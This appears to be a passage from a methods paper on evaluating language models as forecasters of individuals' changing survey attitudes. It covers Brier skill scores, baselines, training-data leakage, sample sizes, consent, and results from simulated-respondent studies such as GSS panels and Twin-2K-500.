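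One hypothetical model for this population predicts all durable change perfectly but otherwise repeats each person's last answer. Its MSE is 0.80, which is 6% better than persistence. A second model cannot predict who will change but estimates each person's disposition very accurately. Its MSE is about 0.45, or 47% better than persistence. Ranking the models by skill over persistence would put the second far ahead, even though only the first predicts change.

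### Forecasting who will switch

For a question with categories, a model can state the probability of each answer, or simply the probability that a person will switch sides. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives someone a 30% chance of switching receives 0.49 if they switch and 0.09 if they don't. Lower is better, and overstating or understating one's real estimate makes the expected score worse. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, give the Brier skill score as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the reference's, the same form as S above. With more than two answers, the squared errors are added up over the categories. On an ordered scale, it is better to compare cumulative probabilities, so that a near miss costs less than a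 distant one.

The GSS question on legalizing marijuana shows how regression to the mean appears in these scores. An earlier draft of the paper by Keskintürk and colleagues gives the full sequence of answers for 2,148 people who responded three times. The table groups them by their first two answers.

| First two answers | People | Switched at the third interview | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 1,022 | 153 | 15% |
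| No, yes | 190 | 75 | 39% |
| Yes, no | 136 | 71 | 52% |
| Yes, yes | 800 | 54 | 7% |
| All | 2,148 | 353 | 16% |

A forecast that nobody will switch (persistence) has a Brier score of 0.164. Giving everyone the average 16% chance of switching lowers it to 0.137, and giving each person the rate for their row lowers it to 0.121. This last forecast has a skill of 26% over persistence, 12% over the average rate, and 52% over the item mean, which gives everyone the same chance of answering yes. The comparison with the item mean is fair because forecasting the answer to a yes-or-no question and forecasting a switch lead to the same Brier score. Most of the row forecast's advantage over the average rate arises because people who have just switched often switch back. A language model used to predict individual changes should beat this forecast, which contains only four percentages.

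Many language-model studies ask the model to pick one answer from a list, which hides how confident it is. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, or use the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Miller (2024) recommends both methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but to reduce random variation in a model's score.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, applied the Brier skill score to changes of mind over a much shorter period. Their data came from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge, called a delta, to a reply that changes it. They cut off each discussion partway through and asked two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 how likely the poster was to be persuaded. The larger version had a skill of −0.35, so its error was 35% greater than the reference's. After the researchers rescaled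 its probabilities using a small amount of data, its skill rose to −0.03, still slightly worse than the reference. Its F1, a common measure that rewards a model for catching real cases and penalizes it for false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.78, which would look respectable on its own.

The scores suggest how this could happen. They imply a reference score of about 0.231, which a constant forecast would receive if either 36% or 64% of the discussions ended in persuasion. If 64% did, a model that always predicted persuasion would have an F1 of 0.78.

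The Brier score has three components: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate people with different chances of the event. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the first two can be calculated by comparing the original forecasts with recalibrated ones and with the climatological reference. Recalibration can correct a model whose probabilities are all too high, but it can't distinguish between people to whom the model gave the same probability. In the marijuana example, resolution is only 0.016, and most of that comes from separating people who had recently switched from those who hadn't.

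### Isolating durable change

Averaging several waves at each end reduces the noise in the target and improves the reference forecast, so less of the model's apparent skill can come from correcting noise in the earlier answers. The next table continues the illustration, with durable change of variance 0.05 between the early and late waves. It shows how much a model that predicted all of that change would gain over the shrunk average of the earlier answers.

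| Early waves | Late waves | Reference MSE | MSE with the change foreseen | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 21% |

The same amount of real change produces about three times as much skill with four waves on each side as with one. This assumes that the change is complete by the first of the later waves and then lasts. If people change gradually, averaging blurs the part of the change that happens within each group of waves, and leaving a gap of a few years between the two groups would help.

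Averaging several questions about one attitude can also remove some of the noise. If four questions measure the same disposition and their noise is independent, their average has a quarter of the noise variance of a single question. But a bad mood on the day of the interview might affect all four answers, and only another interview would average it out. Ahn and colleagues found that shifts of this general kind accounted for 1.3% of the variance in deviations, although their questions covered so many subjects that a mood affecting only political answers might not have shown up. A greater danger is combining questions that only seem to measure the same thing. If someone comes to accept abortion in cases of poverty but not for any other reason, their score on a broad scale of moral conservatism will hardly change.

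The score should also separate changes in individuals from any shift that the whole population shares. For a single question, the mean squared error divides exactly into two parts:

MSE = (average forecast − average answer)² + MSE of the deviations

The first part of the score measures how well the model forecast the change in the population's average answer. The second compares each person's predicted deviation from the average prediction with their actual deviation from the average answer, so a shift shared equally by everyone doesn't affect it. Both averages should cover the same people at each wave, so that dropout doesn't look like a change in opinion.

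Support for legalization among the 2,148 people rose by just over four percentage points between the second and third interviews. That shift accounts for about 1% of the persistence forecast's error, so a model could miss the trend with little effect on a score that doesn't separate the trend from individual change. If support rose by 20 points over a longer period, the shared shift would add 0.04 to the persistence forecast's error, which is large given that the variance of the answers is at most 0.25. A model that had only learned about the trend from text could then appear to predict individual change.

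Ahn and colleagues subtract the mean human answer to each item from both the answers and the predictions, so any error in the model's average stays in the predictions. When they subtracted the predictions' own averages instead, de-meaned R² for their main dataset rose from 4.4% to 5.7%. Subtracting the predictions' own averages is better for a test that scores population shifts separately, because otherwise a bad forecast of the trend also lowers the score for individuals.

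A model can predict real change and still score worse than a strong reference forecast. A model that predicts every durable change but otherwise repeats the last answer has an MSE of 0.80, a third higher than the 0.60 of the shrunk average of two earlier answers. Its skill against that reference is therefore −33%, even though its forecast contains information that the reference lacks. To detect that information, a researcher can fit a regression that predicts the later answer from the earlier answers and the model's forecast, then check on new people whether including the forecast reduces the error. In this case the error would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, which is the full gain available from knowing who will change.

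Another check is to shuffle the predictions between people. Ahn and colleagues reassigned the language model's predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times. De-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%, so the model's small success depended on information about the right person. To test for foresight, a researcher could shuffle predictions only among people who gave the same earlier answers to the question. This would preserve any accuracy that comes from regression to the mean, since these people all have the same expected movement towards the average. If the score didn't fall, the model had added no information beyond those earlier answers.

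Another useful check is to run the whole scoring procedure on a population in which nobody changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model to see how much they differ even though the model has not changed. For a panel, the researcher would keep the real early answers and simulate the later ones from fixed dispositions and noise. Any apparent skill at forecasting change would then be an artefact of the scoring.

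### Why exact matches and pooled correlations mislead

The simplest score is the percentage of answers that a model gets exactly right. It is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts change, because the most accurate single guess is nearly always that a person won't switch. On marijuana, the persistence forecast is right for 83.6% of people at the third interview. Of the four groups in the table, only those who went from yes to no were more likely than not to switch again. Forecasting a switch for that group raises accuracy to just 83.8%, the highest possible from the first two answers alone. But using the same two answers reduces the error measured by the Brier score by 26%.

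Exact-match scores also depend heavily on which questions are in the test. In the Dutch study by Jia and colleagues, a language model with no information about the respondents matched 47.8% of their answers to the core questionnaires, and the best version with personal histories matched 53.6%. The variability of people's answers was the strongest predictor of whether the model answered correctly, followed by the number of response options. Almost any model would score high on a test of yes-or-no questions that most people answer the same way. Ahn and colleagues note that the Dutch study left out a baseline that always gives the majority's answer, on the grounds that calculating it requires the answers being predicted. A backtest on a panel can avoid this problem by using the majority answer from an earlier wave.

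Correlations have a similar weakness when they combine different questions. Hamill and Juras describe a planet with two islands where the weather is random from day to day but one island is warmer than the other. Forecasts drawn from each island's own climate have no skill on that island. Pooling the islands and using their average climate as the reference makes the forecasts seem skilful, and the apparent skill increases with the difference in temperature. If an event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, forecasting those frequencies gives a Brier skill score of 46% against a forecast of 50% everywhere. Scoring each island separately before averaging avoids this problem.

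If 84% of people accept contraception and 16% accept extramarital affairs, a model can learn the difference without knowing anything about any respondent, and its predictions will correlate highly with people's answers across the two questions. In the main dataset that Ahn and colleagues used, the average prediction for each question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. After they removed those human averages, the predictions explained 4.4% of the remaining variance. They also reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people and found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six averaged errors or matches in a way that could give a good score to predicting each question's average answer for everyone, and none reported how well that baseline performed.

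Calculating the correlation for each question separately solves that problem but doesn't show whether a forecast can predict change. In the illustration where nobody changes, copying the last answer gives a correlation of 0.6 with the next one. Correlating predicted change with observed change doesn't solve this either, because a model that predicted the average answer for everyone would have a correlation of 0.45. It would be predicting that high scorers will fall and low scorers will rise, which is what regression to the mean produces.

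### How many people a test needs

Durable change makes up so little of the variance that researchers need either a large sample or many waves to detect a model's contribution. They should at least compare the model and the reference on the same people. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The equivalent in a panel is the reference's squared error minus the model's, calculated for each person. DeMasi and colleagues call a similar quantity "user lift" and recommend reporting how it varies between people as well as its average.

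For an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of people is roughly

n = 7.84 × (variance of the differences) / (average difference)²

If errors are roughly normal and the model adds a little information about everyone, the number of people needed simplifies to about 31/S, where S is the model's true skill over the reference. Detecting a skill of 5% takes around 600 people, 2% around 1,600, and 1% around 3,100. In the illustration with two earlier waves and one later one, a model that perfectly foresaw durable change would have a skill of 8%, detectable with about 360 people. A more plausible model that foresaw an eighth of that change would have a skill of 1%. Treating the two sets of errors as if they came from different people would increase the number needed for that model from 3,100 to over 300,000.

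Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it would if the answers were independent. A model whose forecast for someone is wrong on one question about gender roles will probably be wrong on the next. Miller found that allowing for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, includes the same correction. If each person answers ten questions and the differences in score have a correlation of 0.1 within a person, detecting a skill of 1% takes about 590 people, compared with about 310 if the answers were independent. Different people's answers to the same question are also related, since one court ruling or scandal can change thousands of them at once. A test on ten questions from a single decade could therefore measure skill precisely on those questions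 and still be a poor guide to skill on others.

Researchers who try many models and prompts need a further correction, because the best of a dozen will look good partly by luck. For a single model and prompt, the 2,148 people who answered the GSS marijuana question three times would be enough to detect a skill of about 1.5%. A sample of 500, as in each task of the Dutch study, would reliably detect only a skill of about 6% or more on any one question. In the illustration, 6% is most of the skill that perfect foresight would achieve.

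## Keeping the answers from the model, and other conditions of a fair test

These scores are valid only if the model had no information about the later answers, but a model trained after the survey ended often has some. Researchers call it leakage when information about the outcome reaches a model before it makes its forecast, usually through its training data. This can happen even if the survey isn't in that data. Zhang and Stadie explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) that later events shape both the outcome and what people write about the period, so a model trained on that writing can pick up information about the outcome indirectly.

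### How the outcome reaches the model

In a backtest on the 2010 GSS panel, the most obvious source of leakage is commentary, especially what journalists and pollsters wrote after 2014, when they could describe the whole trend. A model could also get hints about which way opinion had been moving from general history, such as the Supreme Court's legalization of same-sex marriage nationally in 2015.

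Survey documents can also end up in training data. Codebooks give the wording of each question and often the number of people who chose each answer. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) judged that the codebook of the Manifesto Project, a database of party programmes, was probably in training data, but that the project's sentence-by-sentence coding was better protected because users must register to get it. The panels' protection varies similarly, since anyone can download the GSS files, but researchers must register or sign an agreement to get the LISS, SOEP and UKHLS data.

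Researchers can also give the answer away in the data they supply to the model. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on GSS answers from 1972 to 2021 to predict answers to questions that the survey had not asked in particular years. The GSS groups its questions by subject, and answers to a neighbouring question can reveal the missing one, so they repeated their test with whole groups removed. A panel backtest has the same problem if the prompt includes anything recorded at the later wave, such as the person's new marital status or a survey weight calculated after some people had dropped out.

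According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), even the choice of questions can leak information, because people who write a backtest already know what happened. If they pick mainly issues on which attitudes famously changed, a model that predicts change on every question will score well. Choosing questions from the early questionnaire by a fixed rule avoids this.

### Knowing the trend and knowing the person

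A model that has information about only the population's trend can forecast the later average, but this doesn't help it forecast how individuals deviate from that average. However, commentary usually describes differences between groups as well. Suppose that support rose by 30 points among younger people and 10 points among older people, and that each group is half of the sample. After the researcher removes the shared 20-point shift, a model that has information about the age difference can still lower the squared error by about 0.01. The best simple forecast of answers on marijuana had an error of 0.121, so against a similar reference the model would show a skill of about 8%. Shuffling predictions among people with the same earlier answers would not expose the leak, because the forecasts do depend on each person's age.

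A regression fitted to other people's later answers is a better check because it already includes the group trends. If the language model forecasts more accurately than the regression, knowledge of those trends can't be the reason.

Access to a respondent's later answer would inflate all of the model's scores, including those designed to isolate individual change. It is also much less likely, because the model would have to memorize a row of coded numbers from a data file and connect it with the description in the prompt. A researcher can check for memorization by giving the model the first part of a row and seeing whether it completes the rest correctly.

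Even a partial leak can remove most of a forecast's squared error. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth. This leaves (1 − w)² of the squared error, so the leak removes w(2 − w) of it. If a model would have forecast 46% support without the leak and the true figure was 62%, a leak that moves the forecast halfway, to 54%, cuts the squared error by three quarters. The benefit is largest where the outcome was surprising and the media covered it heavily, as with same-sex marriage.

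### Telling the model that it is 2010

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, did this to simulate surveys about inflation going back to 1990. To check that it worked, they asked the simulated respondents about six major events, including the September 11 attacks and the election of Barack Obama. When the prompt set the date before an event, at most 5% said they knew of it, and when it set the date just afterwards, at least 98% did. But this check covers only direct questions about events. Simulated respondents could say they didn't know of Obama's election and still favour answers that became more common after it.

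In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only information from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before every model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, and the others after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap between the two sets overall and 91% on business questions, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which are closer to the subject of a values survey.

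Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found no references to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning written by models trained to reason at length, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter check that splits the stated reasons into separate claims and bases the forecast only on those that pass a date test. This could still miss knowledge that affects the forecast but isn't stated in the reasons.

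Removing dates from the prompt may not stop a model from recalling the answers. In *MemTrial* (2026), an investment test with the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split between assets by 0.13 percentage points a month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points a month afterwards. In a panel survey, a model could often infer the year from the questions and the respondent's circumstances.

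Scores can drop after a model's cutoff even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, and four did significantly better on the earlier of these events. They attribute this to the models' knowledge going out of date. The 52% that Li and colleagues could not remove may partly reflect such differences, because their two sets of questions came from different periods. But they also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September. On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

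Zhang and Stadie show that an older model can help estimate leakage. Suppose a new model has training text up to 2025, an older one has training text up to 2019, and both forecast the same questions in the 2022 and 2026 waves of a panel. Between the waves, the new model's error rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and the older model's from 0.13 to 0.15. The older model's training text contained neither outcome, so its rise of 0.02 must have other causes. The remaining 0.02 of the new model's rise is the estimated benefit of leakage in 2022. Adding it to the new model's error for that wave gives a corrected error of 0.12. The method assumes that the passage of time affects both models equally, which is doubtful when their training text ends six years apart.

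### Models that stop before the outcome

Testing a model on answers given after its training cutoff removes the risk that it has seen them. Results from the 2016 and 2017 surveys used in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) could have been in the training data, so it added a survey of the 2025 German election. The 2023 dividing line in the Dutch test by Jia and colleagues served the same purpose. Using data that is merely recent protects less. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) restricted its GSS test to the waves from 2016 to 2024 and claimed only that this partly reduced the problem.

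An older model allows a longer interval between the end of its training text and the surveys used to test it. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose training text stopped in October 2019, before COVID-19. The model completed statements by a Republican who had voted for Trump and a Democrat who had voted for Clinton on 49 pandemic issues, 500 times for each party and wording. The difference between the parties went in the same direction as in later surveys in 84% of cases. This result was not obvious in advance, since psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3 was wrong on some issues. For example, it predicted that conservatives would be more supportive of proof of vaccination for air travel.

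This was much easier than forecasting individual change. Kozlowski and colleagues scored the direction of a gap between two party labels, so they didn't test whether the model could predict which people would change their minds. They also described the pandemic in their prompts as one of the biggest political issues and each question as controversial, which nobody could have known in October 2019. This wording hinted that the parties would disagree, but not which side each would take. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 in January 2024, so nobody can now test the same model on panel data.

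Researchers can instead train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them, which keeps out later pages. Models also need example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and modern examples can contain knowledge from after the cutoff. The researchers therefore had a modern model write examples using only words from a document of the right year and a fixed list of connecting words.

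However, these models are very weak. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. On MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge with four options per question, the DatedGPT models scored about 23%, no better than guessing. A rival series with 4 billion parameters did no better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a model with 7 billion, but that model's training text stops before 1913, long before any of these panels began. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. If such a model failed to forecast changes in values, a stronger one might still succeed with the same information.

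Researchers can also use date-limited models to measure leakage. Yan and colleagues had theirs rate whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. For the 2024 model, whose training text covered nearly all the outcomes, the figure was 0.33 points. In a panel survey, the 2013 and 2024 models could both forecast answers from 2018, and the difference in their scores would give a rough estimate of how much leakage had raised the 2024 model's score.

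### Registering forecasts in advance

The safest method is to record the forecasts before the survey begins. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) for 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 background information on 1,271 people interviewed in 2025, along with 258 answers from each person. They registered the model's predictions and their method of analysis in July 2026, before interviews for the next wave began. Registration also prevented them from trying many prompts and reporting only the best.

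The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical forecasts. The correlation was only 0.08 when questions were ranked by how much they would divide conservatives from liberals, though few of these local questions divided them much. The survey is a repeated cross-section, so Bafna and colleagues could not score predictions for individuals, and the questions were new, so there were no earlier answers from which to measure change. The same procedure would work on a panel if it used a wave that has not yet taken place, or at least one whose results are unpublished, as in the economic forecasts of *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026).

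The choice between these methods depends largely on how many years a forecast must cover.

| Method | Example | Possible interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a current model to ignore later events | Answers from 2010, forecast for 2014 | As long as the panel | Later knowledge still affects the forecast |
| Forecast answers from after a current model's cutoff | Answers from 2025, forecast for late 2026 | Months to a few years | Little durable change |
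| Use an old model | Answers from 2019, forecast for 2026 | Several years | Weaker model, which may no longer be available |
| Train a date-limited model | Answers from 2013, forecast for 2025 | Ten years or more | Much weaker model |
| Register a forecast now | Answers from 2026, forecast for 2036 | As long as researchers will wait | No result for years |

The proposal concerns change over many years, but the strongest models have the latest training cutoffs, which leave the shortest periods of survey data they can't have seen. One compromise is to give a current model someone's answers from 2010 and ask it to predict their answers in late 2026. The model can't have seen the 2026 answers, but it has been trained on about fifteen years of text about how each group's opinions changed, so the result would be meaningful only if the score removed those trends.

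### Changes that come from the survey

Even with no leakage, people dropping out of a panel can shift its average when nobody's views have changed, and can also hide real changes. Suppose that 100 people in a panel of 1,000 change their minds, perhaps because of a divorce or a move that also makes them harder to reach. If half of them drop out, compared with 30% of everyone else, only about 7% of the remaining panel will have changed their minds, instead of 10%. Survey weights help only to the extent that the recorded facts about people explain why they left.

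Interviewing the same people repeatedly can change their answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who had never thought about income differences may read about them after the first interview and answer differently at the second. Others may remember their previous answer and repeat it to seem consistent, even though their view has changed. In 2008 and 2010 the GSS interviewed new people alongside those it had questioned before. Comparing the two groups can reveal conditioning if the researcher also accounts for dropout.

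Question wording also matters. The GSS asks some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor", and far more people want to increase the second. Switching from one phrase to the other between waves could create a large apparent change of opinion or hide a real one. Wu and colleagues say simulated respondents avoid the weaknesses of dropout and changing wording. A backtest can't avoid these problems that way because it needs real people's later answers.

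The GSS also changed how it collects answers, from mostly face-to-face interviews until 2018 to mainly a web questionnaire during the pandemic, and a combination of the two since then. In 2020 it also re-interviewed people who had first taken part in 2016 or 2018, mostly online, so their answers differ in method as well as date. People may admit to unpopular opinions more readily when no interviewer is present. A man who told an interviewer in 2018 that same-sex relations were not wrong at all, then chose "always wrong" online in 2020, may have disapproved all along. Greater candour online could also hide a real softening of someone's views. Subtracting the average shift from each person's answer doesn't solve this, because only some people were concealing their views. To measure the effect of the method, a survey has to assign people at random to the web or an interviewer in the same year.

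### Consent and access to the data

Panel members agreed to take part in research, but nobody asked them whether a machine could forecast their future opinions. In a backtest the later answers already exist and researchers normally publish only averages, so the risk of harm seems small. A registered forecast is more sensitive because it concerns opinions that a living person may not yet hold. Hundreds of answers can identify someone even without a name, and European data protection law specially protects information about political opinions and religious beliefs. Asking for fresh consent would be fairer, but telling people their forecasts could change their answers.

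Access agreements are a more immediate obstacle, because they commonly limit use to approved researchers and forbid passing records to others. Sending records to a commercial model copies them to a company's servers, which may break those terms unless the archive gives permission. If the company kept the records for training, its next model might also contain the answers. Researchers can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on their own computers, though it may be weaker than the best commercial ones. The public GSS files have the fewest restrictions, so they are the easiest to use with commercial models but also the most likely to be in their training data.

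## Tests over weeks: what models recover when people answer twice

The best-known tests of simulated respondents cover weeks rather than years. They measure how well a model can infer how one person's opinions differ from other people's, which it would have to do before it could forecast how those opinions will change. They can't test whether it can forecast change, because few people change their minds within weeks.

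In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked them to tell their life stories, then asked about particular subjects, such as how they had been thinking about race. Participants also answered GSS questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. They reported that the simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

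### How to read the 85%

The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. If a man gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions when asked again, and the model matches 68 of his original answers, the score is 68/80, or 85%. The division adjusts for people's inconsistency, but it gives full credit for answers that a stranger would have guessed.

Park and colleagues rewrote the paper in November 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, left out 27 GSS questions that the interview had largely covered, and reported plain accuracy as the main result. The table adds the old ratio. Its last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between always giving the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency.

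| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Divided by people's consistency | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.2% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

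A method that gave everyone the same answers would therefore score 75% on the original measure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, notes that simulations built from demographic facts scored about 70% in the original study and treats the 15-point difference as the value of the interview. That comparison is more informative than the 85% alone. In the rewritten paper, using demographic facts barely improves on giving everyone the most common answer, while using the interview closes half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

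A model's accuracy can exceed people's consistency. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer by mistake 11% of the time. Two answers from the same person will agree about 80% of the time, because a mistake at either interview usually makes them differ. A model with perfect information about people's real opinions would match 89% of their answers, which is 111% of their consistency.

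In the economic games, a model can score well without information about the individual by predicting which of the five games draw larger amounts from nearly everyone. This is because the correlation is calculated across all the games together, like the pooled correlations discussed earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported a 66% correlation on this measure in the original study. In the rewritten paper, the interview simulations had a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices on the same kind of measure, before any adjustment for unreliable answers. Park and colleagues also looked within each game to test whether the model could identify the more generous players. The correlation there averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

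### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn and colleagues designed their analysis to separate information about questions from information about people. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose average support for a carbon tax is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a woman answers 85. She tends to answer about 5 points above average whatever the question, which is her person signal. Her support for this tax is 20 points higher than that tendency would predict, which is her person-by-item signal. The last 10 points are noise, perhaps because she had just read about a flood. If the noise is −5 when she answers again a month later, she will say 70, although her opinion hasn't changed.

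The person-by-item signal matters most for forecasting values because it contains a person's lasting views on particular questions. The person signal, by contrast, may reflect little more than a habit of choosing high numbers.

Researchers can't separate lasting views from noise using a single answer, so Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four waves. The last wave repeated 88 earlier questions, and 49 of them suited the analysis. People answered these 49 about four weeks apart. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8% of the variance in deviations from the item mean, the person signal 6.4%, and noise 38.8%. The two signals together made up a stable 61.2% of the variance, and unreliable answers can't explain a model's failure to predict that portion.

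The researchers scored existing predictions for these questions and for three other datasets. The first came from a "mega-study" in which people from the Twin-2K-500 pool answered new questions from 18 studies. The second, SocSci210, contains 210 social science experiments, and the third came from the ANES survey of the 2016 election. Accuracy measures differ between datasets, so figures in the table below are comparable only within a row.

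| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Squared correlation with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The table also shows that the models captured little about individuals, with their predictions explaining only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, they explained 5.3%, less than a tenth of the 61.2% that could have been explained.

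The model recovered about a third of the person signal in Twin-2K-500 but only about 10% of the larger person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model did not receive, recovered 58%. A single earlier answer also contains noise, so with 54.8 parts of signal to about 37.5 parts of noise, it could recover at most around 59%.

In a panel backtest, the model would normally receive the person's earlier answer to the question, so it would start with most of this information. The 10% measures what the model can work out from the rest of the person's record. Any evidence that the person is about to change their answer would also have to come from there.

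Political questions gave better results. On ten items about people's own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, out of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 items unrelated to that policy task, it recovered 0.4 points out of 49.7. The model recovered about a quarter of the lasting, question-specific differences on policies and less than a hundredth on the other items. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personal records lacked information relevant to the other items or the model failed to use it. Their ANES result also came from political questions and was the highest of the four, even though it used GPT-3, by far the oldest model.

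### Richer records, newer models and fine-tuning

In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations when it received no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a person's full survey record. The hundreds of further answers in the full record added only about as much as a few demographic facts had. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%, so newer models did not do better here.

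Those models are no longer the strongest, but the interview study allows a comparison with a more recent one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the GSS rose from 56.2% with demographic facts to 65.6% with the interview, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 60.4% to 69.4%. The newer model was about four points more accurate in both cases, but the interview helped it no more than it helped GPT-4o. Much of the newer model's advantage may have come from better guesses about how people answer in general, since GPT-4o with demographic facts had been less accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

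Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, made models' answers more lifelike but did not improve predictions of individuals. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on people's survey answers, its predictions for the mega-study had 93% of the spread of real answers, up from 63%, but its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced recovery from 5.7 points to 0.5. A researcher who checked only the spread of answers in the mega-study would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting individuals.

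Fine-tuning can help with questions that appear in the training data. On SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. Off-the-shelf GPT-4o-mini explained 1.5% in the first group and 1.8% in the second. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions it had to predict. It reached 75.2% accuracy, more than two percentage points above Claude Opus 5.5 with the same personal information. Panels repeat their questions, so researchers could do something similar in a backtest if all the training answers came from before the forecast date.

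Simpler statistical methods can also learn from other people's answers. Ahn and colleagues' ridge regression explained about three times as much of the variance in deviations as the language model did in Twin-2K-500, and about twice as much in the mega-study (9.0%). Park and colleagues used boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each GSS answer from a person's other survey answers. The trees reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with both the survey answers and the interview. They needed only about 200 other people's answers per question to match the model with the interview alone.

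These methods need other people's answers to the target question, so language models are still useful for questions nobody has asked before. But in a long-running panel, thousands of people have usually answered the question already, so a language model is worth using only if it beats the statistical methods.

### More favourable results

Olivier Toubia's team, which built Twin-2K-500, found that its simulations came close to people's own consistency. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation, the model reached 89.0% of that consistency, but predicting each question's mean answer for everyone reached 92.6%. The mega-study, which Toubia also worked on, used the same kind of simulation but correlated predictions with answers separately for each question, and the average correlation was about 0.2. The two findings are compatible because predictions can be close to most people's answers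 while capturing little of how those people differ.

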